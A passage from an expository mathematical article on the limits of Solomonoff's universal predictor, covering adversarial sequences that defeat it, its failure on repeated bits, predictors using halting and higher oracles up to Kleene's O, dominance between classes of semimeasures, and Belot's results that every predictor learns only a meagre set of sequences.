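In June 2009 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed such a sequence on a mailing list about logic. Yudkowsky had argued that using M does not mean assuming the universe is computable, and that M only has to predict it as well as any computable method. Dai's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009) proposed a game in which a computable rule beats M. In each round, M and the rule both guess the next bit, and the rule always guesses 0. An opponent with an uncomputable device always makes the bit the opposite of M's guess.

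Each bit is the opposite of M's guess, so M is always wrong. The rival is right only when M guesses 1 and the bit is 0, so its lead is the number of times M guesses 1. Dai considered it intuitively clear that this number is infinite, and this can be proved by contradiction. If M stopped guessing 1 at some point, all later bits would be 1s. The sequence would then be computable, so M would learn it and start guessing 1 again.

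Dai's sequence always continues with a bit to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2, so it is Martin-Löf random and half its bits are 0s in the long run. M therefore loses by an even larger margin, since the rival is right about half the time and M is never right. The opponent may need 0″ to settle exact ties. If it has only 0′ and uses the shrinking errors above, M can guess correctly at step n only if its two forecasts differ by at most 2^(−n−1).

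Yudkowsky replied that predictors should be scored by accumulated log probability, and that M's dominance then bounds how far any computable predictor can get ahead of it on every sequence, computable or not. He expected M's forecasts to approach 50%, so that M would be wrong at every step but lose only a finite amount to a rule that always forecasts 50%. The bounds above confirm this.

| Predictor on Dai's sequence | Share of correct guesses in the long run | Log loss after n bits |
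|---|---|---|
| M | none | between n and n + k |
| Always 0, with certainty | half | infinite from the first 1 onwards |
| Always probability 0.6 for a 0 | half | about 1.03n |
| Always 1/2, guessing by coin toss | half | n |
| A machine with an oracle that computes the sequence | all | 0 |

If M gives 0 a probability of 0.5001 and 1 a probability of 0.4999, and the next bit is 1, its log loss is 1.0003 bits, barely more than the 1 bit it would lose by giving each value a probability of 0.5. If we count wrong guesses instead, the same forecast is an error. M could avoid guessing wrong every time by choosing each guess at random with its forecast probabilities, as long as the opponent had to fix the bit before M guessed.

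Dai answered that some theorems about Solomonoff's predictor do limit the number of wrong guesses. But those theorems assume a computable source. No such limit could hold on every sequence, because for any fixed guessing rule, some sequence makes every guess wrong. On that sequence, the rule falls without limit behind "always 0" if it guesses 1 infinitely often, and behind "always 1" if it doesn't. Dai's game therefore exposes a weakness that M shares with every other deterministic guessing rule.

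Dai then accepted the log-loss bound for predictors that compute their forecasts, but suggested that a computable reasoner could also hold beliefs it cannot compute, such as a probability of 1/BB(100). One version of the busy beaver function defines BB(n) as the largest number that any n-bit program prints before stopping, and no program can compute it for every n. But BB(100) is a single fixed number, so some program prints it, even if nobody can identify that program. A predictor that always forecasts 1/BB(100) is therefore computable, and M's log-loss bound applies to it. A reasoner could fall outside the bound only if its forecasts depended on infinitely many values of BB.

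### A pattern that M fails to learn

The sequences above contain no computable pattern for M to miss. But M can also fail to learn that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11…. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane discovered this failure, and remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that any child would quickly learn the pattern.

This failure would not occur if each odd bit were the one to which M assigns the lower probability. With shrinking errors, M would lose at least n − 0.68 bits on the first n odd bits. A computable predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to each odd bit and probability 1 to each repetition loses n bits on the first n pairs, and M's regret against it is bounded. M's total loss on the repeated bits would therefore be finite, and its forecasts for them would converge to 1.

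The adversary has to use M's leak instead. It looks for strings after which M gives nearly all its probability to the output ending. For any number n, the following procedure finds one:

1. Start with an empty string z, and keep approximating M's probabilities from below.
2. Whenever M's probability for z0 or z1 turns out to be above 2^(−n), extend z by the other bit.
3. Continue for as long as such extensions occur.

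Each extension leaves behind a string to which M assigns a probability greater than 2^(−n). No sequence can begin with two of these strings, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ extensions. After the last extension, M assigns z0 and z1 a probability of at most 2^(−n) each.

M assigns z itself a much higher probability. The procedure is a program that needs only the number n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits to specify, and it prints z and then nothing more. M(z) is therefore at least a constant times 1/n². The probability that any bit follows z is at most a constant times n²/2^(n−1). For n = 50, n²/2^(n−1) is about 4 × 10^(−12).

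Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together, choosing n large enough each time to outweigh the effect of the earlier strings, and then write every bit twice. Any program that prints an initial segment of the original sequence and then stops printing can be modified to print the doubled version and stop printing halfway through a pair. At infinitely many of the repeated bits, M therefore assigns at least a fixed positive probability to no further bit appearing, so the probability it gives the true bit is below 1 by at least that amount. A machine with 0′ can compute the sequence because the oracle makes it possible to determine when z will never grow again.

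M's regret against the computable predictor above is still bounded on this sequence. M's total loss on the repeated bits is infinite, so it must be offset by a lower loss on the odd bits than coin flipping would give. This is possible because short programs print the strings from which the adversary builds the sequence.

### What normalising changes

Normalising M makes its forecasts for the next bit sum to one, but it doesn't help against Dai's opponent. Leike and Hutter note that normalising preserves the ratio of the two forecasts, so the less likely bit stays the same.

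Normalising M does help with the repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues consider any program that, given the bits so far, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If its predictions on a sequence are always right and it makes infinitely many of them, normalised M's probability for the predicted bits converges to 1, whatever the other bits are. Such a program can predict the repeated bits, so normalised M learns to predict them too. Normalising does not change the ratio between M's probabilities for 0 and 1, so even ordinary M eventually guesses every repeated bit correctly. Its only failure on these bits is that its probabilities do not converge.

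The proof compares M's probability for a wrong bit with its probability for the right one:

1. If a program's output breaks the rule, we can detect this and stop the program at that moment. Up to a constant factor, M's probability for the string with the wrong bit is therefore no higher than the probability that a random program prints exactly that string and stops.
2. A program that prints a string and stops needs only a small change to flip the last bit. The probability of printing exactly the string and stopping is therefore about the same for the right bit as for the wrong one.
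3. Along any infinite sequence, the probability of printing exactly the opening so far and stopping becomes a vanishing fraction of M's probability for that opening.

The third step was an unpublished theorem of Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public proof of it. Their paper, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026), proves the convergence by another route and also shows how fast it is. The number of selected positions at which normalised M gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/C is at most about C(log C)², times a constant that depends on the rule. Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would satisfy this bound, and their sum is infinite although the sum of their squares is finite.

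Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the squared errors always have a finite total, which they bound by an expression that grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule. But even for the rule "every second bit is 0", they show that there are strings of length n on which the unsquared errors add up to at least a constant times log n/(log log n)². If the whole sequence is computable, the unsquared errors also have a finite total.

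The convergence theorem also weakens Dai's last argument in the 2009 exchange. Yudkowsky had asked for a case in which M leads to bad decisions without a hostile opponent. Dai proposed runs of 1s with lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, separated by 0s. In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whatever the bit is, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. Dai argued that it is best to bet on 1 every time, but that an agent using M would keep betting on 0 when the current run reached lengths with short descriptions, such as twice the length of the previous run, and would fall behind without limit.

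But "the run does not end at exactly twice the previous length" is a computable rule, and it holds from some point on. M's probability for a 0 at that length therefore converges to 0 and eventually stays below 2^(−100), and the agent then stops making this bet. The same is true of every other length Dai gives as an example. The argument needs infinitely many mistakes at lengths that no such rule covers, and Dai does not show that these occur.

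The theorem requires a rule that always either predicts or abstains after finitely many steps. Suppose a sequence has a 1 for each program that stops and a 0 for each that doesn't. A rule can correctly predict every 1 by running the corresponding program until it stops, but at every 0 it runs forever, neither predicting nor abstaining. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for rules like this one.

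They also left open whether normalised M learns rules that give only probabilities for the selected bits. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* asks a closely related question about ordinary M. Suppose a fair coin determines the odd-numbered bits and an uncomputable adversary, who sees all the bits so far, chooses the even-numbered ones. The question is whether M's forecasts for the coin's bits converge to 1/2. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns such probabilistic rules, but the proof does not settle the question for Solomonoff's original predictor.

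## Solomonoff's predictor with a halting oracle, and with each further jump

In May 2014 a commenter on the web forum LessWrong wanted a sequence that AIXI always gets wrong. AIXI is an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's predictor to forecast what it will observe. The commenter proposed asking for the predictor's guess at each step and writing down the opposite bit, or 0 if it had no preference. Someone replied that a halting oracle is enough to compute this sequence, and that an inductor covering all machines with halting oracles should be able to learn it. Computing a sequence that defeats that inductor would require a higher oracle, and the same would hold at each further level.

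Another participant asked whether AIXI's hypotheses include AIXI itself, which would make the sequence ill-defined. The answer was that they don't, because AIXI is not computable. Strictly speaking, M does belong to the class of semimeasures it dominates. The class lacks the rule "compute M's forecasts and write the less likely bit", because no program can compute those forecasts. A program with a halting oracle can follow this rule, so a predictor that covers such programs can learn the sequence.

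### One predictor for each oracle

Give the universal monotone machine the oracle 0^(n), so that every program it runs can consult the oracle, and feed it coin tosses as before. Mₙ(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. M₀ is Solomonoff's M, M₁ uses the halting oracle, M₂ uses 0″, and so on. The earlier proofs still work when every machine in them has the same oracle, so for each n:

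- Mₙ learns every sequence that 0^(n) can compute. If an input of L bits prints the sequence, Mₙ's total loss is at most L bits.
- 0^(n+1) can compute Mₙ's forecasts, by the Limit Lemma, but 0^(n) cannot, by Putnam's proof.
- 0^(n+1) can also compute a sequence zₙ that defeats Mₙ. At each step it writes a bit that Mₙ considers no more likely than the other, up to the shrinking errors of the previous section.
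- Mₙ₊₁ learns zₙ, because a program with 0^(n+1) prints it.

The 2014 reply is therefore right, as long as the recipe tolerates these small errors. Settling exact ties might take one more jump.

| Predictor | Oracle its programs use | Sequences it learns with finite total loss | Oracle that computes its forecasts | Oracle that computes the sequence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | none | those computable without an oracle | 0′ | 0′ |
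| M₁ | 0′ | those computable from 0′ | 0″ | 0″ |
| M₂ | 0″ | those computable from 0″ | 0^(3) | 0^(3) |
| M₃ | 0^(3) | those computable from 0^(3) | 0^(4) | 0^(4) |

The third column is exact. If M₀'s total loss on a sequence is finite, the probability it assigns to the sequence's opening falls towards a positive limit, say 0.10, as the opening gets longer. Once that probability is below 0.12, no two continuations of the same length can both have a probability above 0.06, because together they would exceed 0.12. The true continuation always has a probability of at least 0.10, so a program can find it by approximating M₀ from below until some continuation passes 0.06. The sequence is therefore computable. The same argument with an oracle covers the other rows.

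The second and fourth columns differ by one jump because some programs stop printing bits. In general, 0^(n) cannot decide whether a program that uses it will ever print another bit, but 0^(n+1) can.

M₀ is the only predictor in the table whose forecasts are limit computable, which is the minimum requirement Leike and Hutter set for an ideal predictor. The others learn more but don't meet this requirement.

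### A 500-bit program and a million bits of data

If a 500-bit input makes the universal machine with the halting oracle print z₀, M₁ loses at most 500 bits on the whole infinite sequence. It makes at most 500 wrong guesses, and it gives the true bit a probability below 0.9 fewer than 3,290 times, since each such bit adds more than 0.152 bits to the loss. M₀ loses at least 999,999.3 bits over the first million symbols, so its loss exceeds M₁'s by more than 999,499 bits. The gap then grows by about one bit at every step.

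Any 500-bit program that runs without the oracle and prints an endless sequence gets a bit of z₀ wrong by step 501, because each new bit of z₀ removes about half the remaining weight or more. A comment on a later forum post, *An anti-inductive sequence*, argues for a much looser bound, that the sequence must contradict any hypothesis with initial weight p within 1/p steps. For a weight of 2^(−500), that would be 2^500 steps.

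Predictors higher in the series do almost as well on easier data as those below them. A short instruction can make a machine with 0″ simulate a machine with 0′, so if this instruction takes 20 bits, M₂ loses at most 520 bits on z₀. In general, each predictor in the series dominates all the earlier ones, so its regret against any one of them is bounded on every sequence.

z₁ defeats both M₀ and M₁, but M₂ learns it. M₁ loses about n bits on the first n bits of z₁, and M₀ can do better by at most a fixed amount because M₁ dominates it. Neither loses much more than n bits, because both dominate the uniform measure.

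M₀'s forecasts on z₁ converge to 1/2, although Hutter and Muchnik showed that some versions of M do not converge to 1/2 on some Martin-Löf random sequences. The proof starts from Solomonoff's bound on expected squared errors, which *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) restates. If the data are fair coin tosses, the squared differences between M₀'s forecasts and 1/2 have a finite expected total. A machine with 0′ can compute each of these differences to any accuracy, so any sequence on which their total is infinite fails a randomness test that uses 0′. Since z₁ is Martin-Löf random relative to 0′, it passes every such test, so the total on z₁ is finite and the forecasts converge to 1/2. M₀ learns neither z₀ nor z₁, but its forecasts still reflect the difference between them.

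### What the halting oracle adds, in terms of ordinary programs

We can describe M₁ without mentioning an oracle. Let M(x | m) be the version of M in which every program receives the number m as an extra input. For a given string x, the probability M(x | m) may rise and fall as m grows. Bienvenu, Muchnik and colleagues (2012), in *Limit complexities revisited [once more]*, prove that its lower limit, roughly the highest level it eventually stays above, equals M₁(x) up to a constant factor.

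An ordinary program that is given m can simulate a program that prints x with the help of 0′. As in the proof of the Limit Lemma, it replaces the oracle with a list of the programs that stop within m steps, which produces the same output once m is large enough. For all large m, M(x | m) is therefore at least a constant fraction of M₁(x).

In the other direction, we have to show that M₁ dominates the lower limit. The difficulty is that a direct definition of the lower limit has one more alternation than 0′ can handle. Bienvenu and colleagues avoid this by building a slightly larger semimeasure:

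1. Take a string x, a fraction r and a starting number N, and consider raising x's probability to at least r in M(· | m) for every m from N onwards. Raise the probabilities of x's own openings too where necessary.
2. Use 0′ to check whether this would push the total probability above 1 for any m. This is a halting question, because a program could eventually detect such a violation.
3. If there is no violation, make the change permanently and record r as a lower bound for x.
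4. Repeat this for every combination of x, r and N.

If M(x | m) is already at least r for every m from N onwards, step 3 changes nothing and so always succeeds. The recorded bounds are therefore at least as large as the lower limit. They form a semimeasure that a program with 0′ can approximate from below, and M₁ dominates every such semimeasure.

Bienvenu and colleagues cite a theorem of Andrej Muchnik about the universal semimeasure for machines with 0′ that assigns probabilities to whole finite strings instead of openings. By this theorem, an ordinary program can print an endless list of strings in which the lower limit of each string's share of the list is exactly its probability under that semimeasure. Nobody reading the list could tell how close the shares so far are to their limits.

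Ordinary compression also distinguishes z₀ from z₁. Andrei Kolmogorov first considered calling an infinite sequence random if no program that prints one of its openings and stops is shorter than that opening by more than a fixed number of bits. These programs need not mark their own end. Martin-Löf showed that no sequence meets this condition for all its openings. Some sequences meet it for infinitely many openings, and by a theorem of Joseph Miller and of André Nies and colleagues, these are exactly the sequences random relative to 0′.

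So infinitely many openings of z₁ are almost incompressible in this sense. But 0′ can compute z₀, so z₀ is not random relative to 0′. For any number c, all but finitely many openings of z₀ have programs more than c bits shorter than themselves. M₀ cannot use these shorter programs. They are shorter only because a program's length carries information of its own, whereas M₀'s universal machine reads its input bit by bit with no signal of where it ends. Any input that makes that machine print an opening of z₀ is at least as long as the opening.

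### Which classes contain a dominating member

M₀ belongs to the class that it dominates. The natural larger class to check for the same property is everything limit computable, since M₀'s forecasts are already at that level. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2000), which proposes extending Solomonoff's theory to programs that can revise their output, reports that the limit-computable class has no dominating member and credits the proof to Marcus Hutter.

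The proof concerns probabilities for whole strings. Suppose P is limit computable and dominates every other limit-computable assignment. Divide the strings into blocks, with at least 2n strings in block n. In each block, pick the string to which P gives the least probability, and let Q give that string n times as much and every other string in the block zero. The chosen string has at most 1/(2n) of P's probability for the block, so Q's probability for the block is at most half of P's, and Q's probabilities add up to at most 1. But Q exceeds P by a factor of n on the string chosen from block n, so no constant multiple of P is at least Q on every string.

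Q must also be limit computable, so the choice of string in each block must eventually settle. If two strings in a block have the same probability under P, a program's guesses about which is less probable may alternate forever. An earlier choice therefore stands as long as the guesses at P's probabilities change by less than a factor of two. Each choice then settles, and Q still gives the chosen string in block n at least n/2 times the probability that P does.

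Hutter (2003) included this result in a systematic classification in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, and gave the proofs in the 2005 paper. Hutter compares seven classes of measures and semimeasures and asks, for each of the 49 pairs, whether some member of one class dominates every member of the other. The answers all follow from four basic cases.

| Can a semimeasure of this kind dominate the whole class? | All computable measures | All lower semicomputable semimeasures | All limit-computable measures |
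|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | no | no | no |
| Lower semicomputable | yes, M₀ | yes, M₀ | no |
| Limit computable | yes, M₀ normalised | yes, M₀ normalised | no |

Hutter proves the last column by taking the proof that no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures and giving every machine in it a halting oracle. This is enough by the Limit Lemma.

Hutter notes that there is no largest class of semimeasures that a limit-computable predictor can dominate, so the lower semicomputable semimeasures are not the largest. Given any limit-computable predictor, 0′ can compute a sequence that defeats it. Averaging the predictor with the deterministic measure for that sequence gives another limit-computable predictor, which dominates that measure as well as everything the first predictor dominated.

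### A class between M₀ and M₁

Schmidhuber also found a natural class that is larger than the lower semicomputable one and still contains a dominating member. It comes from machines that read coin tosses and may revise what they have printed, as long as each revision moves the output forwards in dictionary order. Such a machine can change 0110 to 0111 or to 10, but not to 0101. A program can approximate from below the probability that the output is x or comes after x in dictionary order. The probability that the output begins with x is the difference between two such probabilities, so its approximations can rise or fall.

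The output of these machines always settles. The first bit can change from 0 to 1 only once, after which the second bit can change at most once, and so on. A universal machine can therefore imitate all of them without determining which ones settle. If machines could revise their output freely, some bits would alternate forever. Schmidhuber proves that no program can correctly determine in the limit, for every machine, whether its output settles.

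The dominating member of Schmidhuber's class predicts some sequences much better than M₀ does. One example is the binary expansion of Gregory Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a suitable universal machine halts when its input bits are coin tosses. A program can approximate Ω from below, so the binary digits of its successive approximations move only forwards in dictionary order. The dominating member therefore learns Ω's digits with finite total loss. M₀ loses about one bit per digit, because Ω is Martin-Löf random. The better predictor does not need a stronger oracle, since 0′ can compute the forecasts of both.

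The dominating member of this class also fails on a limit computable sequence. 0′ can compute that member's forecasts, so it can also compute a sequence that defeats them. The sequence's measure falls outside the class. *An anti-inductive sequence* includes a simple analogy from a comment, in which a rule predicts the next number by fitting a polynomial of the lowest possible degree to the numbers so far, and each actual number is 1 larger than predicted. Starting from 1, the predictions are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, and the sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16…, which follows an exponential rule and no polynomial one.

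Closing the gap would require a predictor that is computable with some oracle and learns every sequence computable with that same oracle. Changing the class of hypotheses cannot achieve this, because Putnam's proof assumes only that the forecasts are computable with the oracle.

### The failure at every level

As Sterkenburg notes, relativising Putnam's proof and the proof with runs of 1s rules out a universal predictor at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Those proofs cover forecasts that a program with the oracle can compute or approximate from below. Forecasts that such a program can approximate from above can be defeated too. The true forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to at most 1, so at least one is no more than 1/2, and its approximations eventually fall below 0.51. We wait until the approximation for one of the bits does so, write that bit and move on to the next one.

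Weakening the computability requirement therefore always enlarges the class of sequences that a universal predictor would have to learn. Sterkenburg asks a related question about normalised M₀, whose forecasts are only limit computable: why shouldn't someone who accepts such forecasts use a plain mixture of all limit-computable measures instead? This mixture learns every sequence that M₁ learns, and its probabilities sum to one. But by Hutter's theorem it is not limit computable, so using it means accepting a predictor at a higher level, where the same question arises.

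Kusum describes the mismatch for any deterministic oracle A, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same question. Some semimeasure dominates all those that a program with A can approximate from below. Its forecasts are limit computable relative to A, but a program with A cannot compute them. A program with the jump A′ can compute them, but it can also approximate a larger class of semimeasures from below, and it cannot compute the forecasts of a semimeasure that dominates this larger class.

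The oracle A can also be a low oracle of PA degree that can run a predictor for all computable bit sequences, instead of one of the 0^(n). The jump of such an A is only 0′, so the halting oracle can run Solomonoff's predictor relativised to A. This predictor learns every sequence that M₀ learns and also some uncomputable ones. The halting oracle can also compute the sequence that defeats this predictor, and M₁ learns that sequence too.

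## Predictors beyond every finite number of jumps

Each predictor M_n learns the sequence that defeats the previous predictor. A single predictor can combine all of them and learn every sequence computable with a finite number of jumps. A sequence defeats this predictor too, and the oracle that computes the predictor's forecasts also computes that sequence.

### Joining all the finite jumps

The oracle 0^(ω) combines all the finite jumps. Given two numbers n and k, it returns whether k is in 0^(n). It is stronger than every 0^(n), because it also contains 0^(n+1). A machine with 0^(ω) can decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is true. It counts how many times the sentence alternates between "there is" and "for every", then consults the finite jump for that level. No single 0^(n) is enough, since a sentence can have any number of alternations.

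A sequence is arithmetical if some 0^(n) can compute it. The following mixture learns all of these sequences:

R(x) = ½ M₀(x) + ¼ M₁(x) + ⅛ M₂(x) + …

Suppose a 300-bit input makes the universal machine with 0^(3) print some sequence. M₃ then loses at most 300 bits on it. R gives M₃ a weight of 1/16, so R loses at most 304 bits.

A machine with 0^(ω) can compute R, because a single program can compute M_n(x) from 0^(n+1), given n and x. To find R(x) to within 1/1000, the machine needs at most 0^(10), because it can ignore M₁₀ and everything after it, whose weights add up to 1/1024. Greater accuracy takes higher jumps, and no finite jump is enough for all of R's forecasts. If 0^(k) could compute them, it could also compute a sequence that defeats R, but R learns every sequence that 0^(k) can compute.

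### One sequence against every M_n

0^(ω) can compute R's forecasts, so it can also compute the usual adversarial sequence against R, denoted z_ω. R loses at least t − 0.68 bits on the first t bits of z_ω.

This sequence also defeats every M_n, because R dominates them all. M₉, for example, has a weight of 1/1024 in R, so its loss can be at most 10 bits lower than R's. Its loss on the first million bits is at least 999,989 bits. For the same reason, z_ω is Martin-Löf random relative to every 0^(n).

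At the finite levels, computing M_n's forecasts took one jump more than its programs use, because some of those programs stop printing. The arithmetical sequences are defined using the oracles 0^(n) for all finite n, and none of these oracles is the strongest. The oracle 0^(n+1) can decide whether a program that uses 0^(n) will stop printing, and 0^(ω), which joins all the finite oracles, contains 0^(n+1). It therefore supplies every jump that R needs.

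Solomonoff's predictor for machines with 0^(ω), which we can call M_ω, learns every sequence that 0^(ω) can compute, including z_ω. Its forecasts require the next jump, 0^(ω+1), so the predictor is again one jump above the sequences it learns. 0^(ω+1) also computes a sequence that defeats M_ω.

### Jumps along the ordinals

We can keep jumping to get 0^(ω+2), 0^(ω+3) and so on, and then join all of these to get 0^(ω·2). An ordinal such as ω or ω·2, which does not come immediately after any other, is called a limit. To join the earlier oracles at a limit, we need a list of ordinals that approaches it. A program has to produce this list, because an arbitrary list could contain information that no program can compute.

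An ordinal is computable if some arrangement of whole numbers has that length and a program can decide which of any two numbers in it comes first. For example, putting all the even numbers before all the odd numbers gives an arrangement of length ω·2. There are only countably many programs, so only countably many ordinals are computable. The first ordinal that is not computable is the Church–Kleene ordinal. It is countable, so whole numbers can be arranged to that length, but no program can decide the order of the numbers in any such arrangement.

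The hyperarithmetical sequences are those that 0^(α) can compute for some computable ordinal α. They include z_ω and every arithmetical sequence.

To refer to these levels, the logician Stephen Kleene gave the computable ordinals numerical names. In one version, 0 names the ordinal 0, and if n names an ordinal then 2^n names the next one. The finite ordinals are therefore named 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on. If program e prints names of larger and larger ordinals forever, 3·5^e names their limit. Many programs print 0, 1, 2, 4, 16…, so ω has many names. Clifford Spector proved that the choice of name does not affect how strong the resulting oracle is.

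It is much harder to tell which numbers are names. To check 3·5^e, we have to know that program e never stops printing names, and some of those names may refer to other programs that need the same check. Every route back through these references must end at 0. This is a condition on every possible infinite route, and we cannot express it as an arithmetical question.

The set of all names is called Kleene's O. An oracle for O can compute 0^(α) for every computable α. No such 0^(α) can compute O, because it could then compute its own jump. A predictor that uses every level with a name therefore needs an oracle stronger than all those levels to determine which names are valid.

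### Hyperarithmetical predictors

If a predictor's forecasts are hyperarithmetical, some 0^(α) can compute them. Putnam's proof still works when every machine is given 0^(α) as an oracle, and it produces a sequence that defeats the predictor. The same oracle computes this sequence, so the sequence is also hyperarithmetical. Therefore, no hyperarithmetical predictor learns all hyperarithmetical sequences.

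With Kleene's O as an oracle, we can run a predictor that learns every hyperarithmetical sequence. We mix the versions of Solomonoff's predictor for all the named levels, giving the version for name a the weight 2^(−a−1). The oracle lets us decide which numbers are names and compute each version's probabilities. As with R, the same oracle also computes, with no further jump, a sequence that defeats the mixture and every hyperarithmetical predictor.

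The adversarial sequence also avoids every hyperarithmetical set of probability zero, which makes it random in a sense that Martin-Löf suggested in 1970. *The complexity of Π^1_1 randomness* (Greenberg and Monin, 2014) gives an equivalent condition, that the sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to 0^(α) for every computable ordinal α. The adversarial sequence meets this condition because the mixture dominates the predictor at each level.

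### A counterpart of Solomonoff's M

M is the mixture of everything that a program can approximate from below. Its counterpart at this level uses processes that run past all finite steps. A set of numbers is Π^1_1 (read "pi-one-one") if we can define it by "for every infinite sequence…" followed by an arithmetical condition. Kleene's O is such a set. Hjorth and Nies, in *Randomness in effective descriptive set theory*, treat a Π^1_1 set as a list that grows through stages numbered by the computable ordinals. This gives the following correspondence.

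| Ordinary computation | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| steps 0, 1, 2, … | stages numbered by the computable ordinals |
| computable | hyperarithmetical |
| a program can list the members | Π^1_1 |
| the halting oracle, 0′ | Kleene's O |
| limit computable | computable with Kleene's O |

Hjorth and Nies list all machines of this kind that read a self-delimiting input and print one finite string. Their universal machine reads a d-bit code and then simulates machine d. On random input, the probability that it prints a given string is therefore at least 2^(−d) times the probability that machine d prints that string.

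These are probabilities of complete strings, while prediction requires the probability that an endless output begins with x. A similar construction works. We go through the stages of any Π^1_1 list of claims of the form "the probability of x is at least r" and accept each new claim unless it would push the total above 1 for some finite set of strings, none of which extends another. No total can first exceed 1 at a limit stage, because any violation involves only finitely many claims and would have appeared earlier. Each list yields a semimeasure, and a list that already describes a semimeasure keeps all its claims.

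A weighted mixture of these semimeasures, M*, belongs to the class and dominates every member, so it is universal in its class in the same sense as M. M's other properties also carry over. The sequences that M* learns with finite total loss are exactly the hyperarithmetical ones. Its forecasts are not hyperarithmetical, but Kleene's O can compute both them and a sequence that defeats M*. Sterkenburg's objection to M also applies to M*, because the probabilities M* gives to whole strings meet the condition that defines the class but its forecasts do not.

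Limit stages cause some new difficulties. Hjorth and Nies give each machine input a piece of the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose the inputs 00, 0100, 010100 and so on receive pieces of length 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. After any finite number of these steps, the point 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary, still lies in an unused piece. After all of them, it lies in no unused piece, although it was never assigned to an input. Hjorth and Nies prove that such lost points always have total length zero, so there is still room for later inputs.

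A more serious difficulty arises when the machines also consult an oracle. Solomonoff's construction works relative to every oracle, which is how M₀ led to M₁, M₂ and the rest. Bienvenu, Greenberg and Monin (2015), in *Continuous higher randomness*, report that the counterpart for complete strings fails for some oracles, where no semimeasure in the class dominates all the others. They require each claim to depend on only finitely many of the oracle's answers. At a finite stage, finitely many answers identify the oracles for which a claim would push the total too high, so we can reject the claim for exactly those oracles. After infinitely many stages, such oracles may agree with an acceptable one on arbitrarily many answers, so no finite number of answers separates them from it. Bienvenu, Greenberg and Monin (2019), in *Bad oracles in higher computability and randomness*, construct an oracle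 that has no universal randomness test, although in ordinary computability theory every oracle has one.

### Predictors without any oracle

Now let a predictor be any function from finite strings to forecasts, whether or not any oracle considered so far can compute it.

**Every countable class of sequences has a predictor that learns every sequence in it.** If the class is listed as s₁, s₂, s₃, …, the predictor mixes the sequences with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and forecasts 1/2 after any string that begins none of them. By dominance, its total loss on sᵢ is at most i bits, so its forecasts converge to the true bits.

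**Every predictor has a sequence that defeats it.** Putnam's construction also works for these predictors. At each step, it picks a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2, choosing 0 in a tie, so the predictor loses at least 1 bit per step.

The second proof applies to the predictor in the first, so the sequence the second proof produces is not on the list. The same proof applies to a predictor defined in the language of set theory, however abstract the definition.

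Predicting with the earliest sequence on the list that fits the data also works. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot notes that both strategies can become severely restrictive once we account for the limits of computation.

### How much a predictor fails to learn

If a predictor learns a sequence, the bits it favours are all correct from some point on, so the opening up to that point determines the rest. There are only countably many finite openings, so each predictor learns only countably many sequences. Together with the first proof above, this means that some predictor learns every sequence in a class exactly when the class is countable.

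Any countable set of sequences has probability zero under coin tossing. We can choose an opening of the first sequence that has probability at most 1/2,000, an opening of the second that has probability at most 1/4,000, and so on. The whole set then has probability at most 1/1,000, and the same argument works for any smaller positive bound.

The set is also meagre, which means it is small in a topological sense. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite string can be extended to one that no member of the set begins with. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, explains the idea with the Banach–Mazur game, in which two players take turns adding bits to a string. The second player wins if the resulting infinite sequence lies outside a given set, and has a winning strategy exactly when that set is meagre. If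 the set consists of the sequences that a predictor learns, the second player can win by adding one bit per turn, always one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2.

A meagre set can have probability one under coin tossing. One example is the set of sequences in which half the bits are 1s in the long run. It is meagre because on every turn the second player can add 1s until they make up 90% of the string.

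Many more sequences count as learned under a more lenient standard, which allows infinitely many wrong guesses as long as the fraction of wrong guesses approaches zero. For example, a predictor that always guesses 1 learns the sequence that is all 1s except at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it copies the bits of z_ω. The predictor makes at most six wrong guesses in the first million bits, although no 0^(n) can compute the sequence. Any other sequence could replace z_ω, so the predictor succeeds on uncountably many sequences.

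Belot proves that these sequences still form a meagre set for any predictor. At each turn the second player doubles the length of the string by adding only bits that the predictor guesses wrong, so at least half the guesses so far are wrong. The set also has probability zero, since any predictor guesses half of coin tosses wrong in the long run. Ongay-Valverde and Tveite prove a similar result for predictors that guess only at infinitely many positions of their choice. Here the second player adds bits until the predictor makes its next guess, then chooses the bit that makes that guess wrong.

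The sequences learned by at least one predictor computable from some 0^(α) or from Kleene's O still form a meagre set, because only countably many predictors are computable from each oracle and a union of countably many meagre sets is meagre.

### Random sources and hard choices

Belot extends the result to random sources, where a predictor's forecasts should approach the source's probabilities. Each predictor learns uncountably many sources, but these too form a meagre set among all probability measures. No matter how we specify a source up to some step, we can continue it with a coin that gives probability 9/10 to the bit the predictor considers less likely, so the predictor's forecast is wrong by at least 0.4. The result depends on how we define closeness between measures. Belot uses the standard definition for such spaces but acknowledges that others are reasonable.

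There is also no best predictor. Belot shows that any predictor that guesses bits has an "evil twin", which always guesses the opposite and learns none of the same sequences. For probabilistic forecasts, the twin gives probability 9/10 to the bit that is less likely under the original's forecast. At every step at least one of the two is wrong by 1/5 or more, so they cannot both succeed on any source. Belot also shows that one can extend any bit-guessing predictor to learn a further countable class of sequences and still learn every sequence it did before.

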